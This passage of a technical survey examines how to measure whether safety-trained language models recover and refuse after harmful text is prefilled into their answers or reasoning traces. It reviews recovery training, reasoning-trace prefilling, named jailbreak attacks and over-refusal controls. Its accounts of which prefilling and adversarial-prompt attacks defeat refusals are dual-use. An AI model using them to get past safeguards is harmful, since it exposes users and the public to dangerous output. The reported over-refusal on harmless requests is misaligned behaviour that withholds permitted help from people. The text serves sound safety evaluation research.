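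Losses in general ability are mostly small. DeRTa lowered Llama-3-70B-Instruct's AlpacaEval score from 97.8 to 94.3 and its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 91.6 to 89.0. Xu and colleagues describe the declines after C2-Syn training as less than 1%, but two of their results are larger. Llama2-Chat fell from 22.97 to 21.83 on GSM8K, and Qwen2 fell from 8.41 to 7.95 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. Both losses are about 5% of the starting score. Llama2-Chat's MT-Bench score rose by more than Qwen2's fell, so some of these changes may be noise. None of their general or safety benchmarks tests for over-refusal, the side effect one would most expect from training on 750,000 pairs about when to stop.

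### When a refusal is only the likeliest continuation

*Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, argues that recovery training can make a refusal very likely after a harmful prefix while harmful tokens still rank high among the alternatives. It proposes training the model to match the target distribution's ranking of possible next tokens as well as their probabilities.

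The loss on a recovery example depends only on the probability of the refusal, so it does not directly reorder the other tokens. The proposed method, PRESTO, penalizes attention to the harmful prefix during training. If the model attends less to the harmful text, that text should have less influence on all of its predictions, including the unlikely ones. This fits Kwon's finding that blocking attention to a prefix restored some refusals in a small chat model, although Kwon blocked attention while the model was answering, whereas PRESTO trains the model to rely less on the prefix.

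The paper tested PRESTO on three open models against an attack that exploits this weakness. The average StrongREJECT score, which grades how harmful the answers are, fell by a factor of up to 4.7. That ratio doesn't show how much harm remains. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score could have fallen from 0.47 to 0.10 or from 0.047 to 0.010, and a model scoring 0.10 would still give harmful answers fairly often. An ordinary recovery curve might not show either drop, because it records what the model writes under normal sampling, where a recovery-trained model would usually refuse with or without the penalty.

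## How does the test change for models that reason before they answer?

A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its answer, with special markers separating the two. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing or complying with its first word, but a reasoning model can switch between refusing and complying anywhere in the trace, where the trace ends, or in the answer. A tester can therefore put harmful text in several places, and each placement gives its own recovery curve.

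### Three places for the prefix

| Curve | What comes before the model takes over | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| R_trace(k) | k harmful tokens at the start of the trace | Whether the model can abandon harmful reasoning |
| R_empty(k) | An empty trace, then k harmful tokens of the answer | Whether it recovers without reasoning, like an ordinary chat model |
| R_own(k) | A full trace by the model itself, then k harmful tokens of the answer | Whether its own reasoning protects the answer |

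The same prefix length k means different things in these curves, depending on whether the harmful tokens are in the reasoning trace or the answer. After 100 harmful tokens in the trace, the model may still have hundreds of tokens in which to reconsider before it starts its answer, whereas 100 harmful tokens in the answer already include part of the harmful content.

R_own(k) also depends on what the model's own trace concluded. If a share q of its traces decide to refuse, then

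R_own(k) = q × R_refuse(k) + (1 − q) × R_comply(k)

where R_refuse and R_comply are the recovery rates after traces that decide to refuse and to comply. Suppose these are 60% and 5% at 20 tokens. A model with q = 90% recovers 54.5% of the time and one with q = 50% only 32.5%, although both are equally good at sticking to a refusal.

The tester should sample many traces, not many answers to one trace. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave four open models 1,946 requests, with five traces per request and five answers per trace. Answers to the same trace varied much less than answers to the same request. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, their compliance scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, had an average standard deviation of only 0.003. Twenty answers to one trace would then be worth little more than one answer. (A harmful prefix might make them vary more.)

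At k = 0, R_trace and R_own are the same ordinary test, but R_empty removes the trace, which can itself change how often a model refuses. Each curve therefore needs its own k = 0 point. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that shortening the traces of three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 model lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT, which was lowest with no trace. *SafeRBench* (2025) switched the trace on and off in Qwen3 models and found that the trace increased risk in the smallest and largest models but reduced it in mid-sized ones.

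A result for a reasoning model is hard to interpret without knowing where the harmful prefix was placed. This applies to Bach and colleagues' Qwen3-8B result, since that model can run with or without a reasoning trace, and to the low refusal rates of gpt-oss in the deep sweep. Struppek and colleagues found that some reasoning models partly resist prefilling but still fail under it.

Measuring all three curves requires control over both the reasoning trace and the answer. Anyone running an open-weight model has that control, but commercial providers can withdraw it. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described trace prefilling as widely supported in commercial interfaces. But the Anthropic page it cited, as it stood in September 2025, is about prefilling Claude's response, which newer Claude models no longer accept.

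### Starting from another model's reasoning

Peng and colleagues tested how far a model follows reasoning it didn't write. They used models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and took the first 200 words of each trace from the least safe (1.5B) and the safest (32B). Other models then continued from those words on the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. GPT-4o judged only the final answers. The table gives the percentage of safe answers:

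| Model | No prefix | 200 words from the 1.5B model | 200 words from the 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 14.0 | 13.3 | 51.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.9 | 20.8 | 63.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 45.1 | 71.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 67.8 | 47.6 | 69.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.2 | 35.1 | 74.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95.2 | 76.7 | 84.4 |

As controls, the 1.5B and 32B models each continued from their own reasoning traces. They scored almost the same as when they started afresh, so prefilling a trace does little by itself. The content of the trace matters much more, and it can make a model safer or less safe. The 32B model normally gives five times as many safe answers as the 1.5B model, but when it continued from the smaller model's opening, it gave fewer than half its usual number.

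Some of these prefixes are harmless because the 1.5B model sometimes reaches a safe answer in its reasoning. The experiment also uses only one prefix length, so it can't show how R_trace changes with length.

### Training on flawed reasoning

Ordinary reinforcement learning seldom makes a model start from bad reasoning, so Peng and colleagues began the reasoning trace with 500 words of flawed reasoning for half of their safety prompts. The inserted reasoning led towards compliance on harmful requests and unnecessary refusal on harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon the inserted reasoning to earn it.

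With the 200-word prefixes from the 1.5B model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave safe answers 98.7% of the time after this training, compared with 79.2% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts. It also answered 91.9% of the safe requests in XSTest, up from 78.0%. When the tester replaced the entire trace, so the model had to answer without any reasoning of its own, it still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time.

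Peng and colleagues varied the length of the training prefixes from 100 to 700 words. Safety generally improved up to 500 words, but both safety and helpfulness declined at 700. Prefilling every harmful training prompt also worked less well than prefilling half, because the model got no practice at starting safe reasoning on its own. Qi and colleagues' recipe similarly uses no harmful prefix (k = 0) in half of its safety examples.

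*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained models on their own failures. During training, a guard model finds the first token at which each trace becomes unsafe. The software cuts the trace there, stores it, and later has the model continue from that point, with a reward for a safe answer. The stored traces change as the model improves, whereas Peng and colleagues fixed theirs in advance.

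They then measured something close to R_trace(k). They collected unsafe traces on WildJailbreak, a set of requests that disguise their harmful purpose, and cut them at several lengths. These are the percentages of safe answers:

| Model and training | 50 tokens | 100 | 250 | 500 | 750 | Whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, original | 13.7 | 16.8 | 11.5 | 8.4 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
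| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 31.3 | 32.8 | 17.6 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| Fixed flawed traces | 38.9 | 32.8 | 21.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 14.5 |
| Its own failures | 74.8 | 64.9 | 55.0 | 45.0 | 44.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 7.5 | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 49.1 | 48.1 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 40.6 |
| Fixed flawed traces | 60.4 | 46.2 | 45.3 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
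| Its own failures | 87.7 | 87.7 | 84.9 | 83.0 | 84.9 | 81.1 |

Training on a model's own failures gave the best results at every length. Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting recovery as stable across depths, which fits Qwen3-8B but not R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, whose recovery rate nearly halved, falling by 35 points. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 131 traces for the first model and 106 for the second, so their standard errors are at most about 4 to 5 points, too small to explain that fall.

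Like C2-Eval, this test has no k = 0 point. The researchers chose traces that were already unsafe, so the original models may well have given harmful answers to most of these requests without a prefix. All four versions of each model also seem to have been tested on the same number of traces. If these were the same traces, the trained versions were recovering from text an earlier version had written.

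The method of Peng and colleagues does much worse in Zhang and colleagues' test than in the original tests. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Peng and colleagues report 98.7% after 200 words, while Zhang and colleagues measured 56.9% after 250 tokens, which is probably a similar length. Zhang and colleagues had to reproduce the method, with different training data and rewards, and their test combines a disguised request with a trace already known to be unsafe. The near-perfect result therefore holds for plain requests and may not extend to harder ones.

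Recovery was much rarer after traces in which the harm was hard to recognise. The two R1-Distill models trained on their own failures gave safe answers in 23.5% and 37% of these cases, and no other version exceeded 10.5%.

### When the outcome becomes fixed

Reasoning models often settle early in the trace on whether to refuse or comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues took prefixes of models' own traces, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled ten completions from each prefix. They chose 32 requests for which different traces led to different outcomes. The first sentence often determined the outcome in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome was settled more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B.

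Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that models commit early to refusing or complying on a broader set of harmful and harmless requests. They cut reasoning traces at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of their length and sampled eight answers from each point. They measured variation as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among those answers. This is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. The average was already below 0.2 (a split of about 95 to 5) after the first fifth of the trace.

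If harmful prefixes work the same way, R_trace(k) should fall mostly early and then flatten. But the models wrote these traces themselves, and training may teach a model to reconsider later. After a flawed prefix, the models trained by Peng and colleagues first questioned their reasoning in the opening quarter of their continuation in only 31.1% of cases, and in the final quarter in 12.0%. A scoring window of 32 or 50 tokens would miss most of these recoveries, so the test has to run until the model finishes its answer.

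Models can also recover with outside help. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) inserts a short safety reminder when a monitor finds that a trace has become unsafe. In models that handle both images and text, a reminder within the first one to three reasoning steps was usually enough to restore safety. Like inserting the assistant header into an ordinary answer, this method tests whether a model can recover when prompted, so R_trace(k) should not include these recoveries.

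The end of the trace may be another weak point. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict from a model's internal state whether it would refuse. In poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal stayed high through most of the trace and dropped sharply at the last few tokens. They trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and replies in ordinary conversations, so it may partly detect a harmful subject instead of an intention to refuse. The researchers got stronger evidence by disabling about 3% of the models' attention heads, which they had identified as suppressing refusal at that point. Attack success rates then fell below 10%.

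### Scoring the trace and the answer

A trace may contain harmful material even when the answer refuses, and occasionally the reverse happens. Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, had GPT-4o judge the two parts separately for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on StrongREJECT, without a harmful prefix:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe trace | 21.4% | 1.3% |
| Unsafe trace | 25.2% | 52.1% |

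The safe rate is 46.6% if only the answer is judged, 22.7% if only the trace is judged, and 21.4% if both must be safe. (The 21.4% is the remainder after the three published figures.) Zhang and colleagues also report a "recovery rate", defined as the share of unsafe traces that end in a safe answer, which would be 25.2 / (25.2 + 52.1), or 32.6%. The same responses could therefore produce a recovery rate from 21% to 47%, depending on the definition. As with a prefix in the answer, the judge should score only what the model adds to the trace.

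The 1.3% also limits how we can interpret the sudden drop that Yin and colleagues found in this same model. The model's written traces rarely look safe when its answer is harmful, so whatever the probe detects before the drop seldom appears in the trace as a decision to refuse.

Judges score traces less accurately than answers. Yun and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels on 100 responses, and all six did worse on the traces. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90% on answers to 85% on traces, and that of HarmBench's classifier fell from 87% to 63%. In *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, 14 of 18 guards did worst on traces. Since 15% of GPT-4o's verdicts on traces were wrong, it could have misclassified many of the responses in the 25.2% cell, for instance because a trace described the harm to explain a refusal.

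Averaging safety ratings can hide a serious failure in the reasoning trace or the answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) rates each on 20 safety principles, using a scale from 1 to 5 where 5 is the most severe. A trace with one 5 and nineteen 1s has a mean of only 1.2, so the paper also reports the worst rating.

The right score depends on who can read the trace. The technical report for the reasoning model *K2-V2* (2025) describes a test in which the model must keep a password secret. The model's answer was sometimes correct even though its trace revealed the password. If users can't see the trace, scoring the answer alone measures what reaches them, but if users or other software can read it, both the trace and the answer have to be safe. Publishing all four cells of the table at every k would let readers calculate whichever rate they need.

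## Can the curve tell deeper safety training from shallower?

A model with a higher recovery curve has not necessarily had deeper safety training. The usual argument from one to the other goes like this:

1. Deep safety training keeps harmful text unlikely after an answer has begun harmfully.
2. When such text is unlikely, the model recovers more often, which raises R(k).
3. So a model with a higher curve has had deeper safety training.

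The conclusion doesn't follow, even if both premises are true. The premises imply that deeper training will raise the curve, but other things can raise it too. The argument also requires one curve to be higher than the other, which may be true only at some prefix lengths.

### What R(k) detects

Qi and colleagues call safety training deep if the model can recover from a harmful start, and they suggest keeping the later tokens of harmful answers unlikely as one way to achieve this. As evidence that recovery training does so, they show that it moved the model's predictions on those tokens further from the pretrained model's. But they measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which reflects any change in predictions, whatever its direction. If the pretrained model gave two harmful synonyms a probability of 50% each and the trained model gave them 99% and 1%, the divergence at that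 token would be 0.64, although harmful text was as likely as before. They also measured the divergence on the same 330 harmful answers that supplied the prefixes for the recovery test, so the divergence and recovery results aren't independent.

Suppression and recovery are also only loosely related. Suppose that at every token after the prefix, a model has a 2% chance of starting a lasting refusal and otherwise continues as it would have without safety training. Over a 50-token scoring window, it recovers 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, of the time, even though training has made each harmful token only 2% less likely. Conversely, training that only leads a model to reword a harmful answer can make the exact text thousands of times less likely, even if the model never recovers. R(k) measures how often a model stops, which probably matters more for safety than the probability of one particular text, but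 it doesn't show how strongly training suppressed that text.

### Other ways to raise the curve

Recovery training may teach a model to refuse after spliced text, whether or not the model gets better at stopping harmful answers. The training examples have almost the same form as the test, with someone else's harmful text followed by a refusal. More generally, safety scores can improve while the property they stand for remains uncertain. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, describe this problem as a version of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

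Refusals alone can't show whether a model has recognised inserted text because, as Wang and colleagues note, it may be reacting only to the harm. A tester could check for this recognition with a procedure from *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). The tester tells the model that there is a 50% chance that researchers wrote the start of its answer, then asks it to look for signs such as an abrupt change of style and give a verdict. If recovery training made a model much better at detecting insertions in harmless answers, part of its higher R(k) could come from recognising inserted text.

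Refusals can also return because something disrupts the harmful continuation. Kwon added random directions, which have no particular connection to harm, to a small model's internal state after an agreeing prefix. Refusals returned in 14% of cases on average, ranging from 0% to 60% depending on the direction. The same disruption made the model refuse only 3% to 4% of harmless requests, probably because a disrupted model falls back on its usual response to the request. A tester therefore could not use harmless requests as a control to detect that the refusals came from disruption.

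Harmless requests are a better check for general over-refusal. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), a paper on making models safer while they generate, includes a crude baseline that puts a fixed refusal phrase in front of Llama-3.1-8B's answers. This baseline scored 99.0% on AdvBench without further training. Its drawback appeared only on harmless requests, where refusals rose from 10% to 29% on one benchmark and from 11.0% to 23.7% on another.

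The matching figure for a recovery curve is F(k), the share of harmless requests on which the model breaks off after k tokens of a suitable answer. Suppose one model has a recovery rate R(100) of 75% and an F(100) of 40%, while another has 60% and 2%. The gap between R and F is 35 points for the first model and 58 for the second, so the second is better at telling harmful answers from harmless ones, despite its lower recovery rate.

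A model might also give fewer harmful answers because it is worse at sustaining any long answer. Running the same test on a copy with its safety training removed would show how often the model can complete the harmful answers.

### Curves that cross

Even if none of these explanations applied, two curves might not have a clear order. Take two invented models with these recovery rates:

| Prefix length k | Model A | Model B |
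|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 70% |
| 20 | 60% | 55% |
| 200 | 10% | 50% |

Model A is safer on ordinary requests and after short prefixes, while model B keeps most of its refusals after long ones. The next table compares them on several summaries, with straight lines between the three points:

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(20) | 60% | 55% | A |
| R(200) | 10% | 50% | B |
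| Average recovery up to 20 tokens | 77.5% | 62.5% | A |
| Average recovery up to 200 tokens | 39.3% | 53.5% | B |
| Half-recovery length | 65 tokens | More than 200 tokens | B |
| R(20) / R(0) | 63% | 79% | B |
| R(200) / R(0) | 11% | 71% | B |

Model A has the better average if the longest prefix has fewer than about 93 tokens, and model B does if it has more. The crossing point also depends on the axis, since straight lines cross at 40 tokens on an ordinary axis but at about 26 on a logarithmic one. With 330 requests, A's 5-point lead at 20 tokens is about 1.3 standard errors if the outcomes are independent, so A may not be ahead there.

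Model B better fits the description of deeper training, because depth concerns what happens once a harmful answer is well under way. But someone who mainly wants a model to recover from short prefixes could reasonably choose model A. A tester can call one curve higher without qualification only if it is higher at every length tested. Otherwise, the tester should name the range, as in "recovers more often after 100 to 200 tokens".

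### What dividing by R(0) changes

Dividing R(k) by R(0) is meant to separate how much a prefix lowers a model's refusal rate from how often the model refuses without one. In the example, the division reverses the models' ranking at 20 tokens.

The ratio is also flawed, because an unsafe model that refuses only 10% of harmful requests at every prefix length would score 100%.

The ratio also isn't the share of original refusals that survive the prefix, because a model may recover on requests that it doesn't refuse without one. Suppose model B refuses 70 of 100 requests at k = 0. After 20 tokens it recovers on 55, of which 45 are among the original 70. The ratio is 55/70, or 79%, but only 45/70, or 64%, of the original refusals survive. For model A, the surviving share is at most 60/95, or 63%. The two models could therefore be nearly tied on this measure at 20 tokens, even though A has the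 higher raw rate and B has a much higher ratio. Calculating the surviving share requires the outcome for every request at both prefix lengths.

### Support from curriculum training

Some of the best evidence for reading the curve as a measure of depth comes from training that used no recovery examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) started with versions of three models whose built-in refusals had already been removed. It trained each model by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The standard form of this training used the pairs in random order.

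Their curriculum sorted the pairs by difficulty, counting a pair as harder if the untrained model's answer was closer to the unsafe answer than to the safe one. Training then ran in three stages of increasing difficulty. Within each stage, the pool widened from easier to harder pairs, and the model from each stage became the reference for the next.

To measure depth, they compared the probability that each model gave to successive tokens of an unsafe answer y before and after safety training:

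δ(t) = log P_before(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log P_after(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

δ is positive only if training made the unsafe token less likely, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence does not show the direction of the change. Averaged over token positions 20 to 100 in 200 unsafe answers, δ was 3.3 after standard training and 9.0 after the curriculum. With natural logarithms, these averages correspond to a typical token becoming about 27 times less likely after standard training and 8,100 times less likely after the curriculum.

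Kumar and colleagues also prefilled 20 harmful tokens on 400 requests, with prefixes from a different dataset. These are the attack success rates, averaged over three training runs for the two trained versions:

| Model | Refusals removed | Standard DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

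More suppression deep in the answer went together with better resistance to prefilling in all three models. Even the smallest gain, 12.5 points, is too large to be sampling error on 400 requests. (The judge read the prefix along with the continuation, which may have raised all the figures.)

Several other explanations for the gains look weak. The training pairs contained complete safe and unsafe answers, so the models had little chance to learn a habit of refusing after spliced text. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were only 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with standard training, so a loss of ability can't account for the gains. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, although that test has no prefix and wouldn't detect whether the models break off partway through harmless answers.

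The study doesn't validate the whole curve, because it tested only one prefix length. It also shows that suppression and recovery are only loosely linked. An average of 3.3 per token over about 80 tokens adds up to 264, so standard training had made the exact unsafe text extremely unlikely. Yet those models still gave harmful answers to 45% of the prefilled requests on average, so they must often have continued with different harmful text. Measuring δ(t) along answers to harmless requests would show how much of the suppression is specific to harm.

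The trained models also differed before anyone added a prefix. Across three benchmarks of ordinary harmful requests, the curriculum cut the rate of harmful answers from 23.5% to 9.9%, so part of the gain after 20 tokens could come from a higher R(0). The published figures allow a rough correction. This table covers Qwen3-8B and includes three partial versions of the curriculum. The last column divides the share of safe answers with a prefix by the share without one:

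| Training | Harmful answers, no prefix | Harmful answers, 20-token prefix | Safe with prefix / safe without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, random order | 38.1% | 60.0% | 65% |
| One stage, fixed order from easy to hard | 34.5% | 59.3% | 62% |
| One stage, widening pool | 18.8% | 44.6% | 68% |
| Three stages, random order within each | 34.1% | 43.0% | 86% |
| Full curriculum | 13.3% | 23.5% | 88% |

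With a prefix, the single-stage widening pool and the three random-order stages are only 1.6 points apart. Their ratios differ more, at 68% and 86%, because the widening pool made the model much safer on ordinary requests. Training in three random-order stages leaves the model giving nearly twice as many harmful answers after a prefix as the full curriculum does, yet its ratio is almost as good.

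The full curriculum beats standard training on both measures. Its ratio is also higher for Llama (82% against 75%) and Yi (87% against 73%), so a higher R(0) probably doesn't fully explain its gains. The correction is approximate, because the requests with and without a prefix came from different datasets and a safe answer isn't always a refusal.

### Failure under adversarial prompts

If a higher curve reflected a general ability to stop harmful answers, it should also predict how a model copes when an adversarial prompt leads it to write the harmful opening itself. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this with four known attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives the attack success rates before and after recovery training:

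| Attack | Gemma-2-9B, before | After | Llama-2-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 18% | 72% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 94% | 58% | 2% |
| PAIR | 70% | 60% | 18% | 6% |
| TAP | 88% | 78% | 40% | 6% |

Under AutoDAN, recovery training nearly eliminated Llama's failures but didn't reduce Gemma's. Gemma's failure rate rose from 92% to 94%, but that is a difference of one request out of 50, so it isn't evidence that training made Gemma worse. On the 100 JailbreakBench requests, Llama's failure rate similarly fell from 52% to 8%, while Gemma's stayed at 76%.

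Gemma's recovery curve gave no warning of this. After forced prefixes of 100 tokens, the recovery-trained version refused about 90% of the time. Under AutoDAN it can have recovered from at most 6% of the harmful answers it began. To see why, let s be the share of requests on which the attack makes the model begin harmfully, and r the share of those on which it recovers. The failure rate is

s × (1 − r) = 94%

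Since s can't exceed 100%, r can't exceed 6%.

In the prefix test, the model gets a plain harmful request followed by text it didn't write, whereas an adversarial prompt alters the request and the model writes the harmful text itself. Either difference could explain the failure. To separate them, a tester could take the harmful answers that Gemma wrote under AutoDAN, cut them to 100 tokens and place them after the plain requests. If Gemma then recovered about 90% of the time, the altered request would be the likely cause. If it still hardly ever recovered, it would probably have learned to refuse only after other models' text.

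Gemma failed despite being able to refuse these answers. When software repeatedly inserted the assistant header into the unmodified Gemma's answers, failures under AutoDAN fell from 92% to 6%. Recovery training had not taught the model to use that ability without the header.

The Llama results fit the usual argument much better, and the earlier experiment by Qi and colleagues also supports it. Their recovery training reduced GCG's success rate against Llama 2 from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench and from 36.5% to 18.4% on HEx-PHI. It also reduced the success rate of an attack that varies the sampling settings from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI. But *Any-Depth Alignment* reports that recovery training also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless requests. Some of Llama's improvement may therefore come from general caution, which would make the model less likely to begin a harmful answer.

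### What a sound comparison needs

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that attack success rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because many comparisons set unlike quantities side by side or use measurements with low validity. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) adds that more data closes only some gaps in the evidence. Testing more requests would settle whether model A really leads model B at 20 tokens, but it wouldn't show whether a model is reacting to harm or to spliced text.

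A comparison of depth between two models would be much more convincing if it met these conditions:

- **Shared prefixes:** both models continue from the same harmful text after the same requests, with the same sampling settings, scoring window and judge.
- **Lengths beyond the trained range:** if either model trained on prefixes of up to 100 tokens, the test should include lengths such as 200, 400 and 800. If a developer hasn't published the range, the tester can only extend the curve as far as the harmful answers allow.
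- **Benign controls:** the tester measures F(k) on harmless answers at the same lengths.
- **Matched R(0):** the models refuse the test requests equally often without a prefix.
- **Unseen sources:** at least one set of prefixes comes from a source that neither model met in training, and another consists of harmful text that the tested models wrote themselves.

Qi and colleagues tested their recovery-trained Llama 2 on prefixes from an unseen source, but none were longer than those in its training. Kumar and colleagues avoid the problem of a trained range, but they tested only one prefix length, and the starting rates were unequal. *Any-Depth Alignment* comes closest to answering the question. It used prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens and separately tested harmless answers at different depths, but its forced prefixes all came from the same altered GPT model.

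To match R(0), the tester should keep only the requests that both models refuse without a prefix in, say, all of 20 samples, then draw new samples to confirm that R(0) is close to 100% for both. One sample per request is not enough, because a model can refuse by chance. If a model had a 70% chance of refusing each of 100 requests, it would refuse about 70 of them on the first attempt, but on a fresh attempt it would refuse only about 70% of those.

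Selection also leaves out the requests that are hardest for the weaker model, so the tester should show the curves for the full set alongside the matched ones. If the curves cross, either model can come out ahead depending on the prefix lengths and summary measure used, so the tester should choose both before seeing any results.
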